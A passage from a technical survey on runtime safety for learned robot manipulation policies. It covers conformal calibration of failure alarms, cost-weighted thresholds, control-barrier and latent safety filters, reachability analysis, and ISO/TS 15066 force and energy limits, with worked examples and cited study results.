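Ranking these values gives a multiplier q, and the alarm goes off when s(t) reaches μ(t) + qσ(t). Suppose q = 3. If the score averages 1 with a spread of 0.5 during the approach, and 8 with a spread of 2 at contact, the threshold is 2.5 during the approach and 14 at contact. A score of 6 then triggers an alarm during the approach but not at contact.

The bound holds strictly only if the mean is computed from different runs than the ones being ranked, as in Römer and colleagues' version. Zhang and colleagues use the same runs for both, which makes those runs look slightly more typical than a new run would.

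The band also assumes that step 200 falls at the same point in the task in every run. Seligmann and colleagues chose a constant threshold for VLA-FAIL because runs of their drawer task varied too much in length. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a similar reason: unfamiliar conditions can change how fast the robot works.

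For contact tasks, it makes more sense to base the threshold on the phase of contact than on elapsed time. The feeding robot's detector similarly predicted the normal score for each stage. A plug insertion might have four phases: approach, first touch, sliding and seated. Calibrating each phase separately to 1.25% keeps the total at 5%, but that takes at least 79 successful runs. Dividing each score's deviation by the normal spread for its phase, then ranking the largest value from each run, takes fewer runs. The ranking needs only 19, plus some others to estimate the means and spreads.

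Phase thresholds depend on the software identifying the phase correctly. If a plug catches on the rim and the software classifies this as sliding, the monitor applies the more tolerant limit during a fault. Each phase also needs a time limit, because a phase that never ends can otherwise go unnoticed.

### Waiting for the signal to persist

A *persistence rule*, like the waiting times in De Luca's detector and TATIC, can greatly reduce false alarms. If each of 300 independent checks has a 1% chance of a false reading, an alarm triggered by a single reading goes off in 95% of normal runs, while one that requires three in a row goes off in about 0.03%. The real benefit is smaller because readings are correlated.

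Developers can build the rule into the score before calibrating, by replacing each reading with the lowest of the last m:

s′(t) = min(s(t), s(t − 1), …, s(t − m + 1)).

If normal runs have single spikes of 9 but otherwise stay below 4, the threshold for single readings must be about 9. With m = 3, the threshold can drop to about 4, and the monitor will then catch a sustained jam with a score of 6 that a threshold of 9 would miss. The conformal bound still holds because the calibration runs went through the same rule. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) follows the same order, smoothing each run's scores over 50 samples, with the most weight on the newest, before taking the maximum.

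The rule delays every alarm by m − 1 checks. Waiting for five readings adds 8 ms with a force sensor that delivers 500 a second, but about 350 ms with a monitor as slow as RC-NF. A very short impact may never satisfy the rule, which is a good reason to keep a separate force limit that triggers on a single reading.

Römer and colleagues found the same trade-off when they averaged scores over longer windows, which improved accuracy but mostly delayed detection. Detection time should not be the only basis for choosing a rule, though. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector that raises an alarm immediately in every run has an excellent detection time but is useless.

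### What a limit on false alarms leaves open

Calibrating the threshold on successful runs guarantees that a new successful run, if exchangeable with the calibration runs, will trigger an alarm with probability at most α. This guarantee does not limit how often the monitor misses failures. A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it for any α, and one that stops 5% of runs at random, without using sensor data, satisfies it for α = 0.05.

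The guarantee also does not give the probability that an alarm is correct. *SAFE* describes a score outside the band as grounds to declare a failure with "nominal confidence" 1 − α, and *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) uses the same expression. With α = 0.05, readers could easily take this to mean that 95% of alarms are real. Suppose a policy fails once in 200 runs, and its monitor has 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. In 20,000 runs, the monitor would catch 95 of the 100 failures and interrupt 995 of the 19,900 successes, so only 95 of its 1,090 alarms, or about 9%, would be real. For half of the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5%, and guaranteeing that rate takes roughly 210 calibration runs.

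Even the false-alarm limit holds only on average over all the calibration sets that developers might have collected, and they normally collect one. If the threshold is the highest of 19 scores, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% whenever all 19 runs fall outside the top 10% of scores, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or 14%. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on images of colon tissue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*. With 10 calibration examples and a target coverage of 90%, 19% of calibration sets gave less than 85% coverage, close to the 0.85¹⁰, or 20%, that the same formula gives. The shortfall disappeared with 200 examples.

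If a threshold is too low by chance and a factory copies it to 500 arms, all of them will have the same excess of false alarms. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) proposes a stricter rule, under which a given calibration meets the target with a stated confidence. With the threshold set at the highest calibration score, 95% confidence in a false-alarm rate of at most 5% requires 59 runs, compared with 19 under the usual rule, which meets the 5% target only on average across calibrations.

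The average can also hide differences between situations. A 5% rate overall could mean no false alarms on three types of socket and 20% on a fourth. Developers can calibrate each type separately if they have enough runs. However, *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that an exact guarantee for each individual case is impossible without assumptions about the data.

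### Calibrating on failures

The same ranking argument, applied to labelled failures, bounds the miss rate. If developers set the threshold at the lowest score among 19 failed runs, a new failure of the same sort has only a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of scoring below all of them and being missed. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) developed this approach for a driver warning system and for robotic grasping. By its analysis, a miss rate of at most ε requires more than 1/ε − 1 failures. In practice, about 30 were enough for a 5% limit with few false alarms, and in many of the setups tested the false alarm rate stayed below 1%.

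Successful runs still help reduce false alarms. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) calibrated a warning system for a quadcopter with 25 unsafe flights and varying numbers of safe ones. Using both safe and unsafe flights preserved the limit on missed warnings and produced fewer false alarms than using either alone. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) calibrates one band on successes and another on failures, so it can label a run as a success, a known failure or something unfamiliar.

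One threshold cannot always satisfy both limits. If the lowest-scoring failure has a score of 4 and the highest-scoring success a score of 9, a threshold of 4 will interrupt many good runs and a threshold of 9 will miss many failures. Only a better score can fix that. The limit on misses also covers only failures that are exchangeable with the collected ones. Jams that an engineer stages by shifting the socket 2 mm may score much higher than the half-millimetre errors that the policy makes by itself. (Testing a finished monitor and bounding its miss rate with high confidence is a different problem, and takes more failures.)

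### When the task, the robot or the policy changes

Exchangeability fails when new runs differ systematically from the calibration runs. A retrained policy is an obvious cause, and *Foundational World Models* lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behavior. Correlation between readings within one run doesn't break exchangeability if the calibration uses whole runs, but a gripper pad that wears down from one run to the next does.

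Römer and colleagues' results show that actual false-alarm rates can be far from their targets. They calibrated on 50 successful runs in simulation and 10 on real robots, then tested mostly on deliberately unfamiliar scenes. Neither of their conformal thresholds reached its target rate exactly. Both produced few false alarms but detected failures late, so for their main results they used a simpler threshold, the mean score at each step plus a multiple of its standard deviation. This threshold has no whole-run guarantee. With it, FIPER caught 92% of failures on average but interrupted 35% of successful runs, although the nominal targets ranged from 1% to 10%. Ten calibration runs could not have guaranteed most of those targets anyway, because the lowest rate they can guarantee is 1/11, or 9.1%.

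The most direct remedy is to collect new runs and calibrate again, which Luo and colleagues consider practical because the calibration sets are small. When the change is known, developers can instead reweight the old runs, a method that *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) builds on. If 20% of the calibration runs used tight sockets and the new site has 50%, each tight-socket run counts 2.5 times in the ranking and each of the others 0.625 times. This works only if tight sockets at the new site produce the same scores as before. *SAFECAST* (2026) prepares for changes by adding perturbed examples to both training and calibration, and reports better detection under shift, but this prepares a detector only for the kinds of change that the perturbations imitate.

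Online calibration adjusts the threshold θ after each successful run:

θ ← θ + η(e − α),

where e is 1 if the run raised a false alarm and 0 if not, and η sets the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 1, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.95 and a quiet success lowers it by 0.05, so the two balance at one false alarm in 20 successes. After N successes, the observed rate differs from α by the total change in θ divided by ηN, which shrinks towards zero as long as θ stays within bounds. No exchangeability is needed.

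For robots, e is hard to observe. When an alarm stops the arm, nobody learns whether the run would have succeeded. In the ContactGuard test, the robot continued after alarms, so the outcome could be seen. Online calibration could also adapt to gradual deterioration. If a worn robot presses slightly harder every week and still completes its task, the threshold will rise with the force, so a fixed force limit must also stay in place.

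Jessica Hullman argues in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) that no method gives valid coverage under distribution shift without further assumptions. Someone still has to choose which kinds of shift to cover.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

A 5% false-alarm target is a convention. Römer and colleagues explain why the right balance between early warnings and false alarms depends on the work. In robotic surgery or shared assembly, an early warning may justify more false alarms. In a warehouse, fewer may be better, because a misplaced object is rarely dangerous and a person has to check every alarm.

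The costs can determine the threshold directly. Let p be the probability that the run will fail, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Raising an alarm costs (1 − p)F on average and staying silent costs pM, if a timely alarm prevents the whole loss. An alarm is therefore worthwhile when

p > F / (F + M).

If a broken socket costs 99 times as much as a needless pause, the robot should pause whenever the probability of failure exceeds 1%.

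The following invented figures are for 20,000 runs with 100 failures. A false alarm costs 1 unit.

| Threshold | Missed failures | False alarms | Total cost, miss = 20 | Total cost, miss = 100 | Total cost, miss = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 1,990 | 2,030 | 2,190 | 2,990 |
| Medium | 5 | 995 | 1,095 | 1,495 | 3,495 |
| High | 20 | 199 | 599 | 2,199 | 10,199 |
| No monitor | 100 | 0 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |

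Each threshold has the lowest expected loss in one of the columns, and when the loss from a miss is small, the low threshold is worse than no monitor. Balanced accuracy, which many of the studies report, also implies a choice about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. It gives equal weight to the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, so for a policy that fails once in 200 runs, one miss counts as much as 199 false alarms.

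Unlike calibration on successes, choosing a threshold by cost requires examples of failure, because it depends on a realistic estimate of p. The costs also change during a task. A pause in free space wastes a few seconds, while a stop during an insertion may leave the plug wedged, so F should depend on the phase of contact too. Where a miss could injure someone, it is safer to set the highest acceptable miss rate first and then minimise false alarms within that limit than to put a price on the injury.

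### Does "statistical guarantee" mislead?

Kladny and colleagues warn that conformal theory can create an "unwarranted sense of safety", because its guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, but how useful the guarantee is in practice depends heavily on that size. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) notes that inexperienced users easily mistake a guarantee that holds on average for one about the individual case. In *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024), Hullman describes an exchange in which the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht questioned the value of average guarantees in general.

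Hullman replies in *conformal prediction and people* (2024) that many measures of uncertainty are useful even though all are incomplete, so researchers should study how people use them. Luo and colleagues make a similar case for robotics, arguing that data from robots are often correlated, which rules out the stronger standard guarantees, but that a weaker guarantee is better than none. Kladny and colleagues still recommend the method when the calibration set is large enough.

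The reply is a convincing argument for conformal calibration over a threshold picked by eye, since the ranking needs no extra data and keeps false alarms from compounding. It is a much weaker argument for using the word "guarantee" in a safety claim, because someone standing next to the robot will think the word covers missed hazards, and calibration on successful runs puts no limit on those.

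## Shielding: replacing an unsafe action

A *shield*, also called a safety filter, checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any that could lead to harm. With an alarm, the robot's next action stays the same until a person or a program responds.

### The parts of a shield

A shield needs a set of safe states, a test of whether the robot can still stay in that set after an action, and a replacement for any action that fails the test. For an arm pressing on a surface, the safe states could be those with a contact force below 30 N. The test could predict the force after the next movement, and the replacement could be the same movement at a lower speed.

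A state within the force limit can still be unsafe. An arm at 29 N that is moving too fast to stop will exceed the 30 N limit whatever its controller does next. The safe set must therefore be *control invariant*, meaning that from every state in it, some available action leads to another state in it.

A fixed force limit that stops the arm is a very simple shield, provided that stopping is safe. An alarm alone is not a shield because it does not replace the unsafe action. The same is true of a force penalty during training, which makes harmful actions rarer but does not check individual actions once the robot is working. MAIA checks plans in advance by choosing among eight action chunks, but it has no replacement when all eight are bad.

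The idea is older than learned robot policies. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), a complex controller that has not been fully verified runs alongside a simple, verified one. The complex controller controls the system while it is in a region from which the simple controller can recover it. A decision module switches to the simple controller before the system leaves that region.

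Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied shields to systems that learn by trial and error. They start from a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for sequences of events, such as "never open the gripper until the object is on the table". An algorithm uses the rule and a coarse model of the surroundings to compute an automaton, a finite set of states and transitions that determines which actions are safe in each state. The shield can either give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the policy chooses it. A list works for a policy with few possible actions, but VLAs output continuous movements that can't be listed, so shields for robot arms usually act after the choice.

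### A barrier function for a press

A *control barrier function*, h, gives each state a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The shield accepts only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The constant α limits how fast the robot may use up its remaining margin. At the highest permitted rate, the margin shrinks as h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never reaches it. More cautious actions leave a larger margin. A robot that starts inside the safe set therefore stays there, as long as it always has an action that meets the condition.

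Among the acceptable actions, the shield chooses the one closest to the policy's proposal:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

In many robot models, dh/dt depends linearly on the command u. The problem is then a quadratic program, which a computer can usually solve within one control cycle.

Suppose an arm presses on a panel of stiffness k, and the command is the speed v into the panel. In the spring model used earlier, the force F grows at the rate kv. With a force limit F_max, the margin is h = F_max − F, so dh/dt = −kv and the condition becomes

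v ≤ α(F_max − F) / k.

With a limit of 30 N, a current force of 25 N, a stiffness of 5,000 N/m and α = 5 per second, the shield lets the robot advance at 5 × 5 / 5,000 = 0.005 m/s, or 5 mm/s. If the policy proposes 20 mm/s, the shield reduces it to 5 mm/s. At 28 N it would permit 2 mm/s, and at 30 N it would permit no further advance. Sideways motion doesn't change the force in this model, so a robot wiping the panel could continue sideways at full speed.

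*Guarding Force* (2024) uses a condition of this form, with a prior estimate of the stiffness and correction terms. *Barrier functions enable safety-conscious force-feedback control* (2022) explains an advantage of setting the force limit directly instead of choosing a stiffness for the arm. An arm needs high stiffness to carry a heavy object, but the same stiffness makes it spring back violently if it drops the object.

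### A correct proof about the wrong panel

The proof is correct for the stiffness the model assumes, but the real panel may be stiffer. If its stiffness is 20,000 N/m and the arm moves at the permitted 5 mm/s for 0.1 s, the arm advances 0.5 mm and the force rises by 10 N, to 35 N. With the assumed stiffness, the force would have reached only 27.5 N.

The proof also assumes that the shield adjusts the speed continuously. If it does so only every T seconds, each interval multiplies the margin by

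1 − αT × (true stiffness / assumed stiffness).

In this example, the margin becomes negative if T exceeds 50 ms. With an adjustment every 20 ms, the margin would shrink from 5 N to 3 N and then to 1.8 N, so the force would stay below 30 N despite the wrong stiffness. Fast force readings can therefore make up for a poor contact model, but not if the shield acts only when a slow policy issues a new plan.

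Another remedy is to assume the stiffest plausible panel. The permitted speed at 25 N then falls to 1.25 mm/s, which the robot can safely hold for 0.1 s on either panel. However, this slows work on the soft panel, where raising the force from 25 N to 29 N would take at least 1.3 s instead of 0.3 s.

The shield needs a separate limit on approach speed for first contact. A barrier based only on force doesn't limit that speed, because in free space the force stays at zero as the arm moves. An arm that strikes the stiff panel at 0.2 m/s would reach 30 N after 7.5 ms if it kept its speed. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* that a single smooth barrier function often stops being valid when the arm passes between free motion, impact, sticking and sliding. The shield may therefore need a different barrier function for each kind of contact.

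The press example also assumes that the arm can change its speed instantly. In practice, motors change its acceleration, so its speed takes time to change. *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) covers such a case, where the command affects only the second derivative of the safety constraint. The test must then account for the arm's current motion as well as its force margin.

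### Finding the states from which it is too late

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes the states from which a robot can no longer avoid failure. In a simplified press, suppose the force rises by some amount in each control step, and the arm can reduce this rise by at most 2 N per step. The limit is again 30 N.

| Present force | Rise in the last step | Force in the next steps with the hardest braking | Smallest margin |
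|---|---|---|---|
| 25 N | 4 N | 27 N, 27 N | 3 N |
| 25 N | 6 N | 29 N, 31 N, 31 N | −1 N |

The present margin is 5 N in both cases, but in the second the arm is already certain to exceed the limit. The last column is the *value function* V, the smallest margin that will ever occur if the robot does its best to stay safe. With ℓ(s) as the margin in state s and f(s, a) as the state that follows action a,

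V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}.

A state's value V is the smaller of its own margin and the value of the best state the robot can reach next. If V is negative, the robot cannot avoid failure. Solving the equation also gives the safest action in every state, which the shield can substitute for an unsafe one.

The barrier method requires engineers to find a suitable h. Reachability instead computes the largest possible safe set, and V can serve as a barrier function. However, the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with 100 values per variable has a million points for three variables, and 10²⁸ for the 14 angles and velocities of a seven-joint arm. For such systems, researchers use reinforcement learning to train neural networks that approximate V, but the approximation has no formal guarantee.

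### Latent safety filters

Even an approximate solution needs a margin function, and there is no simple formula for how close an open bag of sweets is to spilling. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) learned one from labelled images. They first trained a world model, which encodes camera images as a latent state z. They then labelled the images that showed a failure and trained a classifier ℓ(z) to give their latent states a negative value. They obtained V and a safety policy by running reinforcement learning on the world model's predictions, without any further unsafe runs on the robot.

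At runtime, this *latent safety filter* predicts the state the proposed action would lead to. If that state's value is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over for that step.

In one simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. The table gives the results from 50 starting arrangements. It includes results for SQRL, another filter, which estimates the risk of breaking a constraint.

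| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 18 | 0 |
| SQRL, looser threshold | 34 | 14 | 2 |
| SQRL, stricter threshold | 4 | 11 | 35 |
| Latent safety filter | 40 | 10 | 0 |

The policy's training included a penalty for toppling, but without a filter the policy still toppled a block in more than a third of the runs. The latent filter reduced this to one run in five and left no run unfinished. The remaining failures show that the learned value function V was far from exact. In one recorded sequence, however, V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

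A real Franka arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. A policy trained to grasp the bag by its closed end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, it spilled only one sweet. A better policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. These counts include only runs in which the policy grasped the bag.

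### Specifying the constraint with an image

A latent filter trained on spills will not keep objects out of a newly forbidden part of a table. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) lets the user specify what to avoid with an image. The filter encodes the image as z_c and uses the negative similarity between the current state and z_c as its margin, so the margin shrinks as the scene becomes more like the image. Any recorded image can serve as the one to avoid during training, so a single filter can learn to handle many constraints.

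AnySafe sets the threshold for when an image is too similar to a failure by conformal calibration on pairs of images that count as the same failure. For new pairs of the same sort, it then recognises the failure with at least the chosen probability, which was 90% in the real-robot test. This guarantee limits missed failures only in the similarity measure. It does not extend to the robot's behaviour, because the researchers use the same threshold for the value function and assume that the value function's errors are small.

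In that test, a Franka arm swept small objects across a table with a brush. Agrawal and colleagues recorded 30 runs that swept objects close to various forbidden regions, then replayed the commands with the filter switched on. The objects came too close to the region less than 2% of the time. The researchers also trained three ordinary latent filters, each for a different fixed region. When they marked a new region between two of those regions, AnySafe detected the danger but none of the ordinary filters did. AnySafe's main limitation is that it works only with constraint images like those in the world model's training data.

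*CrossSafe* (2026) aims to make one latent filter work across different robot bodies, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) conditions a latent filter on language.

### Overrides that block the task

A filter that switches between a task policy and a safety policy can prevent a failure but still keep the robot from finishing its task. If the task policy's next action would press too hard while wiping, the safety policy may retract the arm, even though slowing it slightly would have been enough. The task policy may then approach again and trigger another retraction.

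*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) compares switching with smoother corrections. Its filter, LatentCBF, chooses the action closest to the policy's proposal that keeps at least a fixed share of the safety margin the safest action would leave. If the safest action would leave a margin of 0.4 and the share is 85%, any action that leaves at least 0.34 is acceptable. The filter searches by scoring up to 7,600 candidate actions, which takes about 10 ms.

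This doesn't work well with an ordinary failure classifier, whose output jumps from clearly safe to clearly unsafe at the edge of failure. Nearly all actions get the same score until just before failure, so the filter can't rank them by risk. LatentCBF's training penalises steep changes in the margin, which makes the score fall gradually. It also includes actions from a task policy, because a value function trained only on the safety policy's actions is inaccurate for other actions.

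The researchers tested the filters on the bag task, with 20 runs from each of three starting positions. One position led to unsafe grasps, one to safe grasps and one to a mixture.

| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 of 60 | 0 | 23 |
| Switching | 0 | 37 | 23 |
| Smooth correction, ordinary classifier | 0 | 37 | 23 |
| LatentCBF | 0 | 12 | 48 |

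The switching filter prevented all the spills but did not increase the number of successful lifts. Safety and success have to be reported separately, because the three filters are equally good when judged by spills alone. The comparison also shows that smooth correction helps only if the underlying score is smooth.

All 12 of LatentCBF's stalls came from the mixed starting position, where its corrections sometimes led to states unlike those in the policy's training data, and the policy could not continue from them. Preventing this would require a policy that can restore progress on the task, which a shield doesn't provide.

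Smoother overrides also disturb the robot's motion less. In a simulated driving task, LatentCBF changed the steering command by 1.1 units on average when it intervened, compared with 2.0 for switching, and neither filter allowed a collision in 100 runs. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) discusses the same choice between switching and smoother overrides for a robot hand turning an object in its fingers. Abrupt switching could be especially troublesome there because a sudden change in one finger's force can loosen the grip.

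### Contact that the model does not cover

A latent filter that works on objects with a new appearance may still fail on objects with different mechanics, just as the barrier function failed with the wrong stiffness. The bag filter was trained only on red Skittles bags. It also prevented spills with green and purple ones, and on a black tablecloth, but it failed with classic and peanut M&M's, which come in stiffer bags. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the training bags, but that the world model could not predict how they would move.

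Latent filters can also be too slow for some contact tasks. The bag filter checked actions 15 times a second, and in the stiff plug insertion described earlier, the force would rise by 67 N between two checks. The latent-filter experiments above measured spills, toppled blocks and distances rather than contact forces, so they are weak evidence that these filters would make pressing or insertion safe. For those tasks, it makes more sense to run a fast force barrier underneath the latent filter.

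One way to handle modelling errors is to measure them and add a safety margin. *Safety-Critical Control for Smoothed Implicit Contact Dynamics* (Lee, Kim and Sloth, 2026) does this for simulated contact. In an idealised model, contact force is zero until the gap between two objects closes, and this sudden change makes optimisation difficult. The paper uses a smoothed model in which force times gap equals a small constant, so the force begins just before contact. Its shield uses a linear approximation of how each command affects the force, which sometimes underestimates the force.

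To compensate, they require the predicted margin ĥ to satisfy

ĥ(next) ≥ (1 − α) h(now) + δ.

Here α is the share of the margin that the robot may use in one step, and δ is the reserve, chosen from the errors in trial simulations. If the prediction never overestimates the margin by more than δ, the true margin is at least (1 − α)h(now), so the force stays within its limit.

Lee and colleagues simulated a box in contact with the ground, a pushed object, a pivoting box and a hopping robot. An ordinary barrier function let the force exceed its limit in all four, though by less than 1%. With the reserve, the force stayed within its limit, but in some cases the shield changed commands more. For the hopping robot, a reserve as large as the biggest observed error increased the average change to the command by 48%.

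A more accurate contact model was not always safer. For the box on the ground, less smoothing reduced the prediction errors, but only one of the four smoothing levels compared, an intermediate one, kept the force within the limit. The reserve also applies only to the smoothed model. Real contact would need a second reserve to cover the difference between smoothed and real contact. The researchers derive this second reserve but do not test it.

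A safety filter can also account directly for uncertainty about an object. Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025), in *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, consider two arms that pass a box between them without knowing its exact mass or friction. Their filter first simulates the whole plan with the most likely values and finds the moments when the grip is closest to slipping or a motor is closest to its limit. It then re-simulates only those moments for 48 × 48 combinations of mass and friction. If the average risk score, weighted by each combination's likelihood, stays below a tolerance, the robot may proceed. Otherwise it can make a cautious test movement to learn more about the box, or switch to a fallback.

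Re-simulating a few moments saves a lot of computation, but a heavier box might already have moved differently before the moment being tested. The average score can also be low despite a serious risk. If 5% of the combinations have the worst possible score of 1 and the rest score 0.2, the average is 0.24, so the plan would pass with a tolerance of 0.3. A limit on the probability of slipping would be safer here than a limit on the average score.

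Learned filters can also treat unfamiliar actions as unsafe. Johansson and colleagues describe a filter, tested with a Jenga tower, that rejects both actions known to make the tower collapse and actions unlike its training data. *When World Models Lie* (2026) is about latent filters whose world model makes wrong predictions. Rejecting unfamiliar actions can block harmless ones, but it would probably have helped with the M&M's if the filter had detected that the new bags were unfamiliar.

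None of these replies provides a proof that covers both real contact and learned perception. Kim and colleagues find that formal support remains weak for long manipulation tasks with much contact, and separate formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence. The barrier condition for the press is a formal guarantee about a model, AnySafe's similarity threshold has a statistical guarantee, and the results with the bag are empirical. If a shield combines such components, the evidence for the whole shield is no stronger than the evidence for its weakest component.

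### Safe sets learned from few failures

A latent filter can protect only against outcomes that its world model can predict, so its training data must include some failures. The bag filter used 150 deliberate spills, 150 safe grasps and 1,000 runs of random movements. Spilled sweets are easy to stage, unlike broken sockets or injuries. AnySafe reduces the problem by letting any recorded image represent a failure. This helps when the forbidden outcome can be staged harmlessly, such as objects lying in the wrong place, but not when the outcome is a crushed part.

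Gaps in the training data can also make a filter too cautious. In a simulated driving test, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy removed all right turns from the world model's training data. The resulting filter classified states as unsafe if avoiding the obstacle required a right turn. This error blocks the task but causes no collision. If the data instead lack a kind of failure, the filter lets the unsafe action through, which is more dangerous and harder to notice.

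More examples don't help if the latent state lacks the necessary information. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can share the same latent state, in which case the filter must treat them alike. In a camera image, an arm pressing on a rigid panel at 20 N may look the same as one pressing at 40 N. If the limit is 30 N, a filter that uses only images must either block the safe press or allow the dangerous one. The paper measures this overlap from labelled examples and compares filters that use safety labels to train the world model, a classifier added afterwards or a separate encoder. In the pressing example, a separate encoder would help only if it also received force readings.

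## Force and energy limits, and when stopping is safe

A limit on force, speed or energy does not depend on a world model or knowledge of the task, so it works the same way whether the robot is inserting a plug or washing a person's arm. It still holds when the policy and the shield above it are both wrong. Deciding what the robot should do when it reaches the limit is harder, because stopping can itself injure someone.

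### How hard a robot may touch a person

IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, lists three ways for people and industrial robots to work together: a person guides the robot by hand, the robot slows or stops to keep its distance, or the robot may touch people, but only mildly. The third, called *power and force limiting*, is the one relevant to a robot whose work involves touching people.

The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016) sets limits for *transient contact*, in which the body part can recoil, and *quasi-static contact*, in which the robot traps it against something. For most of the body the transient force limit is twice the quasi-static one, but the face and skull have no transient allowance. The specification also models each body part as a mass on a spring, which lets designers convert a force limit into a speed limit.

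Let m_H be the effective mass of the body part, k its stiffness, and m_R the effective mass of the robot, taken as half the mass of its moving parts plus the load. The impact formula given earlier, F = v√(km), applies here with the *reduced mass* μ = 1/(1/m_H + 1/m_R) in place of m. The highest permitted speed is therefore

v = F / √(μk).

The last column of the table applies this to an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load, so m_R = 12 kg.

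| Body part | Quasi-static limit | Transient limit | Stiffness | Mass | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | none | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | no contact |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.58 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.72 m/s |
| Forearm | 160 N | 320 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.22 m/s |
| Hand | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s |

The chest and the hand have the same force limit, but the robot may strike the hand more than twice as fast because the hand is light and gets pushed away. A hand lying on a table can't move away, so the robot's full 12 kg counts toward the impact. Keeping the impact below 140 N then requires a speed of at most 0.15 m/s, not counting any force the motors add.

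At 1.35 m/s, the force on a free hand peaks about 4 ms after touch. The fastest collision response described earlier took 9 ms, so a monitor that reacts only after contact can't prevent that peak. The robot has to be moving slowly enough before contact to keep the peak force safe.

A force limit isn't sufficient for a sharp tool, so the specification also limits pressure, for example to 120 N/cm² for sustained contact on the breastbone. A force of 140 N through an edge of 1 cm² would satisfy the force limit but exceed the pressure limit. An arm that is harmless with a sponge may therefore be dangerous with a screwdriver, which is one reason the American edition of the current robot standard uses the term "collaborative application" instead of "collaborative robot". *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard* (Wiley Industry News, 2025) reports this change.

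### What the 2025 revision changed

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Its second part, on robot applications and cells, now includes the content of ISO/TS 15066. The numerical limits seem unchanged, but the source for this, InMotion's *Cobot Safety*, is an unsigned guide. The guide also states that contact testing is now mandatory for anyone who claims power and force limiting. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, ISO/TS 15066 will eventually become a separate standard, and the first part of ISO 10218 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few in 2011.

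The revision also separates weak robots (Class I) from all others. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists a new test for the maximum force of Class I robots, and IBF Solutions explains that their controls have lower reliability requirements.

The technical specification applies only to industrial robot systems, so it doesn't cover a care robot that washes someone's arm, although ISO (2016) offers its principles as useful guidance for other fields. The pressure limits come from tests of when pressure began to hurt healthy adults, and someone with thin skin or brittle bones may need much lower limits.

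### A budget for energy

Speed limits reduce the force of an impact. To limit a sustained push, designers can use impedance control with a spring stiffness K. If software keeps the target within a distance e of the actual position, the steady push cannot exceed Ke. With K = 500 N/m and e = 40 mm, the limit is 20 N, even if the policy commands a point deep inside the table.

The virtual spring then stores ½Ke² = 0.4 J. A policy that can adjust the stiffness can add energy without moving the arm. For example, raising K to 2,000 N/m at the same distance increases the stored energy to 1.6 J. An *energy tank* limits such additions. It is a software variable that tracks how much energy the controller may still add, and the controller subtracts every increase from it. This change requires 1.2 J, so if the tank contains only 0.5 J, the controller rejects the change or makes a smaller one.

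Let S be the arm's kinetic energy plus the energy of the virtual spring, and T the energy in the tank. Moving energy from T to S leaves the total unchanged. Damping takes energy out of S, and the controller may return some of it to T but never more than it took out. So from any starting moment,

net energy given to the surroundings ≤ S(0) + T(0).

This bound does not depend on the policy, so the same limit applies whether the policy is working properly or has misidentified a hand as a sponge.

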